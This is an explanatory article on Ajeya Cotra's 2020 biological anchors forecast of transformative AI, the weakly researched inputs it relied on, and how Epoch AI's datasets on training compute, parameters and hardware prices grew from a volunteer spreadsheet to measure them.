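# Datasets on AI trends and the biological anchors forecast they were meant to refine

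## The biological anchors forecast and the numbers it needed

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) forecasts when somebody will develop transformative AI (TAI), which is AI that would affect society as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released the report as a draft. The anchors are quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, and Cotra used them to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system. She then asked when somebody could afford that much, and arrived at a date around 2050. Several of her inputs rested on little research, as she said at the time. Other researchers, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, have since built datasets that measure those inputs.

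In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview published by Filan (2021), Cotra defined "transformative" AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. This definition doesn't specify the kind of system, so for her calculation she narrowed it to a single trained model, general enough that many copies working across the economy would produce that growth. She used the date when training such a model becomes affordable as a proxy for the date of transformative AI. She thought the real date could be earlier if a collection of specialised models produced the same growth first, or later if data or training environments ran short even though the computation was affordable.

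Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether transformative AI was a serious possibility within 10 to 20 years, because the answer affected how much it would spend on AI risk and what it would fund. Forecasters in the tradition of Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil had expected human-level AI between 2010 and 2030, roughly when a computer as powerful as a brain would become affordable. Cotra objected that such a computer still needs the right program, and that finding the program by training takes far more computation than running it. Her report tries to estimate the cost of that training.

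### Units and growth rates

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures a chip's speed. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well on data. The model's training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Quantities this large are easiest to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, so 10²⁵ is two OOM above 10²³.

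Sources state growth sometimes as a yearly multiple and sometimes as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. For a quantity that grows g times per year,

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

A quantity that grows 2 times per year doubles every 12 months. At 4 times per year it doubles every 6 months, and at 10 times per year it doubles about every 3.6 months. The same formula gives the halving time of a price that falls by a factor of g each year. The base-10 logarithm of g is the rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year.

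### The crossing rule

Spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency determine how much a developer can do in a given year. Spending is the dollars that go on computation for one training run, and price-performance is the number of FLOP each dollar buys. Their product is the training compute of the largest affordable run, which Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast with the same structure, labels "physical FLOP". Algorithmic efficiency rises when better algorithms or better data let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year. If efficiency has risen fourfold since 2020, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2020 terms.

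Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year in which

spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency ≥ training requirement

Efficiency here equals 1 in 2020, and the training requirement is the number of FLOP needed to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Cotra's spreadsheet instead holds the value of a FLOP fixed and lowers the requirement each year, which gives the same result.

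Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If all three quantities grow at steady rates,

crossing year = 2020 + (requirement in OOM − compute affordable in 2020 in OOM) / (OOM gained per year)

Suppose the requirement is 10³⁵ FLOP and the largest affordable run in 2020 is 10²³ FLOP, a gap of 12 orders of magnitude (OOM). If the largest affordable run grows by 0.5 OOM per year, it reaches the requirement after 24 years, in 2044. If it grows by 1 OOM per year, it does so after 12 years, in 2032.

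At 0.5 OOM per year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the crossing by two years. An error in the growth rate scales the whole wait, so raising the rate from 0.5 to 0.6 OOM per year (from 3.2 to 4 times per year) brings the date forward by four years. A modest error in the growth rate can therefore matter as much as a hundredfold error in the requirement, at least when the gap is this wide.

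Unlike the formula, the full model slows growth as each quantity nears a ceiling and treats the requirement as a probability distribution rather than a single number. For each year, the spreadsheet calculates the share of that distribution that lies below the compute affordable at the time. This share is the probability that somebody could train a transformative model by that year.

### The anchors

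The distribution over the requirement combines six hypotheses, each with its own anchor:

- The lifetime anchor equates the requirement with the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- The evolution anchor equates it with the computation that all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared.
- The genome anchor assumes a model that computes about as fast as a brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
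- The short-horizon neural network anchor assumes a brain-sized model of the ordinary kind that can learn from feedback arriving within seconds or minutes.
- The medium-horizon anchor assumes the same model, but with feedback that takes from about a quarter of an hour to several days of experience to arrive.
- The long-horizon anchor assumes feedback that takes from weeks to decades.

The lifetime and evolution anchors give a number of FLOP directly. For the others, Cotra used a formula:

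training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it handles as much material as a person does in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must work before it is clear whether a change to it has helped. P is the number of parameters, and K and α are constants that convert P into the number of data points needed to fit the parameters. Cotra took K and α from machine learning theory and experiments on how language models improve with size.

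Cotra based F on the brain. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, reasoning that each synapse firing takes a few operations to match and that nothing else in the neuron requires much more computation. Cotra centred F one OOM higher, on 10¹⁶, because human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts (she compared cameras with eyes). She then centred P on about 3 × 10¹⁴, using the fairly constant ratio of operations to parameters in current networks.

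The medians range from about 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor to about 10⁴¹ for the evolution anchor. Cotra put most of the weight on the three neural network anchors. She also allowed for the chance that none of the six anchors is enough, setting it at 10% in 2020 and falling to 3% by 2100.

### The values Cotra assumed

Part 4 of the report covers the affordability of the required compute. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes its reasoning at length to compare it with the answers from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The values in the table apply from 2025 on, because Cotra expected a burst of spending before then. The growth columns are converted from her doubling and halving times.

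| Input | Level in 2025 | Rate from 2025 | Growth per year | OOM per year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | – | requirement halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor | 1.22 to 1.41 times | 0.09 to 0.15 | 5 OOM for the evolution anchor, less for cheaper anchors |
| Hardware price | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar | price halves every 2.5 years | 1.32 times | 0.12 | 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar |
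| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | doubles every 2.5 years | 1.32 times | 0.12 | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| All three together | – | – | 2.1 to 2.5 times | 0.33 to 0.39 | – |
| **Median year of the forecast** | **2052** | | | | |

She based her estimate for algorithmic efficiency on published halving times of a little over a year, but lengthened them because she thought broad abilities improve more slowly than performance on narrow benchmarks.

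The hardware value is a compromise between two trends. The price of computation had halved perhaps every three and a half years from 2008 to 2018, and had fallen much faster in the decades before. Cotra thought the recent trend more informative but did not want to extend a ten-year trend over a period several times as long. A technical adviser told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip fitted a halving time of 2 to 2.5 years better. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold from chips specialised for deep learning. For the ceiling, she noted that hardware had improved by 12 OOM in 75 years and guessed that it would improve by half that, 6 OOM, in the next 80.

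Cotra based her spending forecast on estimates of what companies could afford. A $1 billion training run in 2025 would require spending to double about every six months from 2020, which she considered consistent with the recent pace and with the resources of a company like Google. For 2040, she estimated $100 billion for a single run. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and a company worth close to $1 trillion might borrow 10 to 50% of its value for a project that could transform the economy. She also allowed for a whole project costing perhaps 2 to 10 times as much as the computation for its final training run. She based the ceiling of 1% of GDP on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% spread over its four peak years.

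Accounts of the report differ slightly on how quickly spending doubles. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI gives two years, while Hadshar gives 2.5, the figure Cotra also used when she worked through the spreadsheet with Filan. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling about every 2.3 years, so both figures are fair roundings.

A rough calculation from these values gives a date of 2045. In 2025, one billion dollars at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The medium-horizon anchor has a median of about 3 × 10³⁴, which leaves a gap of 7.9 OOM, ignoring any efficiency gains before 2025. At 0.39 OOM per year, closing the gap takes 20 years. The full model gives a somewhat later date, partly because spending growth slows near its ceiling and partly because about 40% of the weight is on larger requirements or on no anchor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*,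 the model gives a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra told Filan that the model's median was 2053 and that she had rounded it to 2050.

### How much work stood behind the inputs

When Cotra released the draft in 2020, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the estimates were "very much in flux" and that "many input parameters aren't pinned down well". Until then, she had focused mostly on the structure of the framework.

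She had spent less time on algorithmic efficiency than on any other component of the model, and wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She told Filan that this estimate was "probably the worst of the three non-anchor estimates" and that she had "basically made up" the ceilings on future progress.

She was hardly more confident about her hardware estimates. Hadshar quotes her calling them "unusually unstable" and the ones in the report "most likely to be knowably mistaken". She meant that better information already existed, such as the semiconductor industry's detailed price forecasts, but she had not read those forecasts or interviewed a hardware expert. She trusted her own forecast for the years up to about 2040, and much less for later years.

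Spending was hard to estimate partly because Cotra had not defined it precisely, as she admitted to Filan. The model uses the amount a company would pay if it believed it had a good chance of getting an extraordinary system. Some readers had told her that a trillion dollars was far too much to expect, while others thought a rational investor would pay much more.

The model used a single value per year for each of the three inputs, but a distribution spanning about 22 orders of magnitude for the requirement. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* mainly objects that the final probabilities therefore leave out uncertainty about prices, spending and algorithms, which makes the forecast look more certain than its inputs allow. The objection seems right, and the inputs did affect the forecast. When Cotra removed algorithmic progress from the spreadsheet during the interview,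 the probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%. With spending doubling every year instead of every two and a half years, it rose to 25%.

### Which inputs a dataset could supply

Researchers can estimate past values of the affordability inputs. They can work out training compute from the model sizes and training times that developers publish, then use the list prices and rated speeds of chips to calculate the cost of a run. Algorithmic efficiency is harder to observe, but researchers can compare how many FLOP older and newer methods need to reach the same performance. With a dataset of many models over many years, forecasters can replace a guessed growth rate with a measured one, including for frontier models, here meaning the most compute-intensive models of their time.

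Cotra's model calculates how much data a transformative model would need but includes no check on whether that much exists. For language models, that depends on the data stock, the total amount of text available for training, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

Some parts of these inputs cannot be measured in advance. Past prices cannot show where hardware progress will stop, and a measured trend in spending covers companies paying for the models of their day, not companies that believe they are about to build a transformative one. Efficiency is measured on tasks that existing models can already do, so nobody can measure how fast the cost of training a transformative model is falling until somebody has trained one.

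The same obstacle is greater for the training requirement. Experiments can test parts of it, such as the relation between parameters and data, and neuroscience may narrow the estimate of how much computation a brain does. But choosing an anchor is still a matter of judgement, and the horizon length, which Cotra named as her biggest source of uncertainty, could be anywhere from one second to several years. In 2021 she told Filan that nobody had studied the horizon length directly.

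Open Philanthropy was by then funding a researcher to trace how the best algorithms for important problems had improved since the 1950s, and Cotra said that "collecting big data sets" of this kind was really useful. For hardware, she thought the existing price records were already fairly good but lacked an accompanying argument about where progress would run out.

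## What had been measured before the 2020 report

When Cotra wrote her report, a forecaster could find several decades of hardware prices, a short series of estimates of training compute, and one broad survey of progress in algorithms. Researchers had collected these data for other purposes, so most of the figures needed some conversion before use in the anchors model.

### Hardware prices

Much of the work on prices came from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace co-founded. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four earlier attempts to track how much computing a dollar buys. Since the 1940s, FLOP/s per dollar had grown tenfold about every 7.7 years. Instructions per second, an older measure of speed, had grown tenfold per dollar about every five years. Over the latest 25 years the rate was closer to tenfold every four years, but it had slowed again in the last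 six to eight years.

Two of the four sources overlap. The economist William Nordhaus took much of his data from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and most of Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber's data also goes back to Moravec, so the agreement between them is weak confirmation. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used a separate set of processor prices. The last source was a Wikipedia table, which AI Impacts called dubious after spending half an hour trying to confirm its latest entry. Nordhaus's figures also differed from other sources by orders of magnitude, and AI Impacts had not yet investigated why when it republished them in *Nordhaus hardware price performance dataset* (2018).

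A tenfold error matters little in a trend that spans 14 orders of magnitude, but it would make a ten-year trend unreliable. For *Recent Trend in the Cost of Computing* (2017), AI Impacts therefore collected new data on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most neural networks. Using launch prices and theoretical peak speeds from Wikipedia, it found that the price of computation was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Using archived pages from Passmark, a benchmarking website, it found a tenfold fall every 12 years.

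The researchers had found many of their own mistakes by investigating unbelievable results. They warned that any remaining errors would tend to produce believable results. Grace (2017), announcing the findings, added that records of past trends seemed to disagree with one another, and called the finding of a slowdown tentative.

AI Impacts published a more detailed study, *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS*, in March 2020, about six months before Cotra's draft. It uses 38,138 prices for 352 GPUs, collected by Passmark from online shops since 2011. The researchers adjusted for inflation, removed the cheapest 5% of prices in each short period as probable one-off sales, and fitted an exponential trend to the cheapest chips that remained.

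They did this for three kinds of operation. Single-precision operations use 32-bit numbers. Half-precision operations use 16-bit numbers, which are accurate enough for much deep learning. Fused multiply-adds combine a multiplication and an addition, and Nvidia had recently added special circuits for them to its chips. The last two columns of the table are conversions.

| Operation | Period | Years for price to fall tenfold | Halving time | OOM per year |
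|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single precision | 2011–2020 | 17 | 5.1 years | 0.06 |
| Half precision | 2015–2020 | 10 | 3.0 years | 0.10 |
| Half-precision fused multiply-add | 2015–2020 | 4.5 | 1.4 years | 0.22 |

Over 25 years, the slowest of these rates would cut the price by 1.5 orders of magnitude and the fastest by 5.6. The fastest rate applies to the operations that matter most for training, but it is the riskiest to extrapolate. AI Impacts suspected that half-precision computing was catching up because designers were giving it more of the chip's area, which is limited. The study also took its prices from a single source, and the researchers did not know how closely these matched the prices companies pay when buying in bulk.

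These series could inform the price-performance input. Cotra's figure for 2008 to 2018, a halving in price every three and a half years, is equivalent to a tenfold fall in about 12 years, which matches what AI Impacts found in 2017. It is unclear whether she took the figure from AI Impacts, because the passages Hadshar quotes give no source for it.

Cotra estimated the current price of computation from a single chip, Nvidia's V100. She took its rental price, about $1 an hour, and assumed that a training run would achieve about a third of the chip's rated speed. AI Impacts' figures give speed per dollar of purchase price, so to get FLOP per dollar from them she would have had to assume how long a chip stays in use.

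She also listed specific improvements she could foresee. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts that examines her model, these were a factor of about 3 from more efficient transistors, 6 from designing chips for deep learning, and 8 from lower costs and margins as chip designs stabilise. Together they make a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years, which means the price halves every 2.8 years, close to the 2.5 years she chose.

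### Training compute and spending

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), an influential post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, estimated how much compute developers had used to train 15 well-known AI systems. Where a paper described the network in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they worked from the hardware:

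training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved

"AI and Compute" assumed that GPUs achieved about a third of their peak speed. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom, trained for five to six days on two GPUs rated at 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s each, which gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind announced in 2017, took about 300,000 times as much. Across the 15 systems, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, so it grew about 11.5-fold, or 1.06 orders of magnitude (OOM), per year.

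In a 2019 addendum, Girish Sastry and colleagues at OpenAI added older systems, going back to the perceptron of the late 1950s. They found that training compute had doubled only about every two years before 2012. AI Impacts' long-run figure implies that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.3 years, so cheaper hardware could explain nearly all of the growth before 2012 but very little of the growth afterward.

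A forecaster's date would depend heavily on which of these trends they extended. The gap between GPT-3 and the median of the medium-horizon anchor is about 11.5 orders of magnitude, which would take 11 years to close at the 2012 to 2018 pace and 76 years at the older pace.

Neither trend matches an input of the anchors model either. To find the growth in spending, a forecaster has to remove the improvement in hardware. If price-performance grew 1.32 times per year, as Cotra assumed for the future, the remaining growth is about 8.7 times per year. Longer training runs and chips better suited to deep learning account for some of this, so spending probably grew more slowly. The most expensive published run that Cotra considered was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, at roughly $1 million. If spending on one run grew 8.7 times per year from there, it would pass 1% of American GDP in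 less than six years.

Ryan Carey had made a similar calculation in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), using AI Impacts' prices. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Carey also took 1% of American GDP as the limit and concluded that the trend could last another 3.5 to 10 years.

Cotra forecast that spending would double every six months until 2025, a more cautious forecast than the OpenAI trend. She thought it quite likely that somebody would complete a $20 million run by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. Hadshar links her remark about the recent pace of spending to *AI and Compute*, although she cites no source in the quoted sentence. Cotra's starting point also included a guess that the largest unpublished run was probably already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar's. Her spending forecast does not use the OpenAI trend for the years after 2025.

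### Progress in algorithms

Grace (2013) wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a broad survey of records of algorithmic improvement, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. She mainly wanted to know how fast software minds might improve once they existed, rather than when they would arrive. She concluded that the gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from better hardware.

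| Domain | Progress found |
|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | performance up 5 to 15% per year in recent competitions |
| Game playing | about 50 Elo rating points per year in chess and one stone per year in Go, with hardware responsible for around half |
| Factoring | record number grew by 5.5 digits per year, with the hardware share unclear |
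| Physics simulation | about half the gain from hardware |
| Operations research | some mixed integer programming algorithms roughly doubled in speed each year |
| Machine learning | shrinking gains in percentage accuracy, with some vision tasks recently faster |

The anchors model takes gains in algorithmic efficiency as an input, and few of Grace's records can be put in that form. Chess is one of the easier cases, because ratings rise fairly steadily as hardware gets faster. If software adds 25 Elo points a year and doubling the computer's speed adds 50, the software gain is equivalent to halving the required compute every two years. If doubling the speed adds 100 points, each halving takes four years. For the machine learning results, a forecaster would need to know how accuracy depends on compute for each task and how much compute each system used. Most of the other records concern the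 compute needed to run an algorithm, whereas Cotra needed figures for training one.

Selection could also bias the estimates, because people tend to report on algorithms that have improved quickly. Grace therefore trusted competitions planned in advance more than retrospective accounts. The satisfiability contests provided the best data of this kind, with 190,074 solving times for 3,015 problems, measured on fixed hardware within each contest. They also showed one of the slowest rates of improvement. The yearly doubling in mixed integer programming came from a field that had attracted attention because of its speedups.

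Cotra considered the study only at second hand when estimating algorithmic efficiency. In the part of her report that Astral Codex Ten reprints, she says she did not examine it in detail because most of it predates the deep learning boom and concerns other kinds of task, and because its results were hard to translate into compute saved on a fixed task. She relied instead on Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who knew the results and thought they were consistent with the required compute halving every 13 to 36 months.

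Christiano's range is hard to reconcile with the results of the satisfiability contests. A gain of 5 to 15% per year, interpreted as a gain in speed, means that running time halves roughly every 5 to 14 years. The range may still fairly summarize the other domains, but it leaves out some of the evidence that Grace had most reason to trust.

Cotra relied mainly on a newer study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found a halving time of about 16 months. She lengthened the published figures because she thought researchers could reduce the compute needed to train a transformative model only indirectly, by improving other models, and might have to make progress on several separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control, before it halved. She did not explain how she got her numbers from these considerations. Hadshar infers that she started from about 14 to 21 months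 and multiplied by 1.7, which gives two to three years. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this step and that some readers would prefer to shorten the figures instead.

### Gaps in the evidence

The modern trend in training compute came from 15 systems, and the study of image classifiers used only six models. With so few points, one bad estimate can change the measured rate. For instance, if Amodei and Hernandez had overestimated AlphaGo Zero's compute tenfold, the rise from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would be 30,000-fold, with a doubling time of a little over four months. Training compute would then have grown about sevenfold a year instead of 11.5-fold. Later work with more systems put the doubling time at about six months.

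Nobody was maintaining a database that covered these inputs. The 2019 addendum extended OpenAI's series backwards, so it did not include AlphaStar and GPT-3, the systems closest to Cotra's starting point. AI Impacts had posted Grace's findings on its website with a note that they had not changed since 2013, even though machine learning had sped up since then. Its 2015 page on computing costs marks Muehlhauser and Rieber's data as no longer available. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covered algorithms more broadly, but it came out after Cotra had released her draft.

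None of these projects measured how much usable text existed in total. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, but there was no comparable estimate for the total.

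## From a volunteer spreadsheet to Epoch AI

The database that filled this gap began as a spare-time project. Jaime Sevilla started a PhD in AI at the University of Aberdeen in 2020 and was surprised that nobody was systematically analysing trends in machine learning, according to Henshall's (2024) *Time* profile, *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*. He and Pablo Villalobos began reading hundreds of papers and recording figures from them in a spreadsheet. They had met when Sevilla, then a first-year undergraduate, gave a talk on AI at his old high school, where Villalobos was a student.

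When the spreadsheet had a little over 100 entries, Sevilla asked in *Parameter count of ML systems through time* for volunteers who could spend an hour a week on it. Anyone who could work out the number of parameters in an image-recognition network from a description of its design qualified. The goal then was to include one system per year from 2000 to 2020 in each main field, such as vision or language.

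### The 2021 release

In June 2021, Sevilla, Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón released parameter counts for 139 systems from 1952 to 2021, along with a post, *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*. As far as they knew, it was the largest public dataset of its kind. Girish Sastry, who in 2019 had extended OpenAI's compute series further back in time, advised them at the start.

They included systems they judged notable. A paper could qualify by having more than 1,000 citations, winning an award such as paper of the year, or being cited as seminal in later work. If a paper described several sizes of a model, they usually recorded the main or largest one.

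They admitted that the selection was biased in many ways. It favoured academic papers over commercial systems, papers in English, recent work, the fields of vision, language and games, and systems they found interesting. They thought they had probably made mistakes, and offered $5 for each error found or system added, up to a total of $600.

The spreadsheet's compilers tended to include papers that made the parameter count easy to find, especially papers about models built to test how large a model could be. If such papers became more common over time, the spreadsheet would overstate the field's growth rate.

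The post offers two tentative findings. The first is that model size did not jump in 2011 and 2012, when deep learning took off. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón suggested that the boom came from steadily improving methods overtaking their rivals, not from an algorithmic breakthrough. Model size is weak evidence about algorithms, because a better algorithm can improve a model without making it larger. Data on training compute, which the sheet did not yet include, later showed a clear acceleration around 2011 and 2012.

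The second finding is that language models began growing much faster between 2016 and 2018. The doubling time of their parameter counts fell from about 18 months to four to eight months. These are estimates by eye, and another passage of the same post gives the later doubling time as three to five months.

### The parameter gap

A year later, *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) fitted trends to a larger set of 238 models and found that parameter counts had doubled about every 39 months from 1952 to 2018 and about every four months from 2018 to 2022.

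The second figure depends on fitting a single trend to all the recent models. Since 2020, developers had released many language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and many with more than 70 billion, but very few in between. A trend fitted only to the models below this gap has a doubling time of eight months, and the models above it show no trend.

Villalobos and colleagues tested whether the gap could be due to chance by simulating 10,000 sets of models with the same dates and random variation around a steady trend. They estimated the probability of so wide a gap at about 1 in 100,000 overall, and at 2% for language models alone, where the gap mostly occurs. The second estimate seems fairer, and it makes a chance gap unlikely but far from impossible.

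Derek Jones, who first noticed the gap in 2021, had suggested that models above a certain size needed specially built computers. Villalobos and colleagues found that developers had trained most models on both sides of the gap on chips that anyone could rent. They preferred two other explanations:

- A single server with 8 or 16 GPUs can train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. For anything larger, engineers have to split the model across servers, and this fixed cost is easier to justify for a much larger model.
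- GPT-3 was ten times the size of any earlier language model, so developers who wanted to beat it mostly tried models at least as large.

They had little confidence that these were the main causes. None of the practitioners they wrote to had named the difficulty of splitting a model as a major factor in choosing its size. They expected the gap to disappear within a couple of years.

### From parameters to training compute

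Sevilla had called parameter counts "hardly the most important metric" when he asked for volunteers, but they were easy to obtain, and research on language models had shown that size was an important influence on performance. Papers often state the parameter count, and otherwise a reader can usually calculate it from the description of the network. Training compute is harder to work out because papers often leave out how many chips the developers used or how long they ran them.

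A trend in parameter counts isn't directly useful in the anchors model, though, because Cotra derived the size of a transformative model from the brain, not from the growth of existing models.

Parameter counts are also hard to compare between different kinds of system. The largest model in the 2021 dataset, a Facebook recommender system, had 12 trillion parameters. That is within a factor of 25 of Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model, though the system was not close to being transformative. Some designs use only a small part of the network for each input, so they can have many parameters but need relatively little computation to train.

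Training compute avoids much of this problem because it counts operations directly. In its documentation, Epoch AI estimates the training compute of an ordinary language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón said they most wanted to add data on compute and dataset size. They hoped to work out how much of the progress in machine learning came from better algorithms and how much from larger models.

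Adding these columns took more people. New volunteers came to weekly meetings, read the papers assigned to them and entered what they found. By the time the compute data came out, the credits listed nine contributors, including Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Tamay Besiroglu of MIT, Marius Hobbhahn of the University of Tübingen and Anson Ho of the University of St Andrews.

In February 2022, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which gave training compute for 123 systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original series. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They also added some entries, with permission, from Akronomicon, Computer Progress and AI Tracker, three other projects that were collecting similar data. They left trends in dataset size for later work.

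### Founding and funding

The compute paper attracted a lot of attention online. Sevilla had already paused his PhD to work on the data, and then looked for donors. At a retreat in April 2022, the group decided to become an organisation and chose the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. Epoch AI sometimes gives its founding year as 2021, when the volunteer work began.

Epoch AI announced itself in June 2022. The founders were Sevilla, Villalobos, Heim, Besiroglu, Hobbhahn, Ho and Edu Roldán, a software engineer. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy and Neil Thompson, co-author of *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, advised them. The research organisation Rethink Priorities was its fiscal sponsor, which let Epoch AI receive grants without first setting up its own charity.

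In 2021, a European Union doctoral grant had paid for Sevilla's work. By February 2022 Open Philanthropy was funding him, and in June it gave the new organisation $1.96 million. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has remained by far the largest donor. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists these grants from it:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | general support |
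| February 2023 | $188,558 | research on broad questions about AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | general support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | general support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | improvements to FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | general support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $600,000 | computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | general support |
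| **Total** | **$47,845,707** | |

This is more than 95% of the donations for which Epoch AI gives an amount, although its list leaves out those under $70,000. The April 2023 grant was larger than the $6.07 million that Epoch had been trying to raise to fund two years of work. Epoch had 13 staff at the time, several of them part-time.

Epoch AI also earns money from companies whose models it tracks. It has built or run tests for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and it asks for full editorial independence over anything it publishes from this work. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. Many database entries include notes on how staff reached the figure, which protect the database better than editorial independence does because outsiders can check the reasoning.

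### How far the anchors model prompted the work

The 2021 release contains little sign that Cotra's forecast prompted the spreadsheet. Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón wrote that they wanted to help researchers and forecasters understand how models had become more complex. Their references include OpenAI's posts on compute and efficiency but not Cotra's report. Sevilla later told Filan (2024), in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, that Epoch AI "was born out of my frustration" at the lack of systematic analysis. The only predecessor he mentioned was OpenAI's *AI and Compute*. He may have left something out three years later, but his account agrees with what he wrote in 2021.

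Within a few months, in September 2021, Heim published *Transformative AI and Compute*, the series that examines Cotra's model, and included an updated plot of training compute. In March 2022, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* used the group's new dataset in Cotra's framework, replacing her estimate of the compute available each year with a projection from 70 years of measured trends.

In its June 2022 announcement, the organisation made this exchange between data and forecasts its research plan. It would measure trends in machine learning and build quantitative models of when advanced AI might arrive. The trends would supply input values for the models, and building the models would show which trends were most important to measure.

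The dates in the anchors model, for example, depend heavily on how fast affordable compute grows. A forecaster who finds this out has good reason to measure compute growth more carefully and much less reason to spend time on parameter counts.

Ho's explanation of Cotra's report was among Epoch AI's first publications and began a series on forecasting models. The announcement defined transformative AI much as Cotra had.

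The volunteers seem to have started the spreadsheet out of a general interest in AI progress, and the anchors model later gave them a specific use for it. This may also have helped them get funding, since Open Philanthropy had produced the forecast and knew how uncertain its inputs were. But *Epoch — General Support* (Open Philanthropy, 2022) mentions only research on trends and on forecasting transformative AI, not Cotra's report.

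Forecasting transformative AI has since become less prominent in the organisation's stated purpose. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla described the mission as improving society's understanding of the trajectory of AI.

### The database in 2026

The original spreadsheet, now marked as deprecated, is still online and lists at least 20 contributors in its credits. Its successor listed 3,731 models in November 2026.

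| Date | Models with a parameter count | Models with a training compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 139 | – |
| February 2022 | – | 123 |
| July 2022 | 238 | – |
| November 2026 | 2,377 | 1,429 |

Paid staff made faster growth possible. In one six-month period, Epoch added 240 language models and 170 compute estimates. Epoch now runs an automated search for new releases every week, and staff aim to add major models within two weeks, according to Epoch AI's *AI Models*.

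Of the 3,731 models, 1,128 count as notable. The criteria still include citations and historical importance, but a model can now also qualify by advancing the state of the art, having more than a million monthly users or costing more than $1 million to develop. The cost criterion brings in important commercial models that have no widely cited paper. It also selects some models because they were expensive, so a trend in cost or compute fitted to the notable set may not hold for machine learning as a whole.

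Users also need to check which definition of "frontier model" applies. The database page uses the term for models that were among the top ten by training compute when they came out, while the documentation uses the top five.

Epoch AI has added separate datasets on chips, companies, data centres and benchmark results. The hardware catalogue covers more than 170 types of AI chip, with specifications and prices, and is the most direct source for Cotra's price-performance input. For spending, the model database includes estimates of the computing cost of training, but only for 225 models (6% of the total).

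## Measuring the computation used to train models

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model. When one does, Epoch AI's staff copy the figure into the database. Otherwise, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the staff estimate it by counting operations or working from the hardware, the two methods in OpenAI's *AI and Compute*.

### Counting operations

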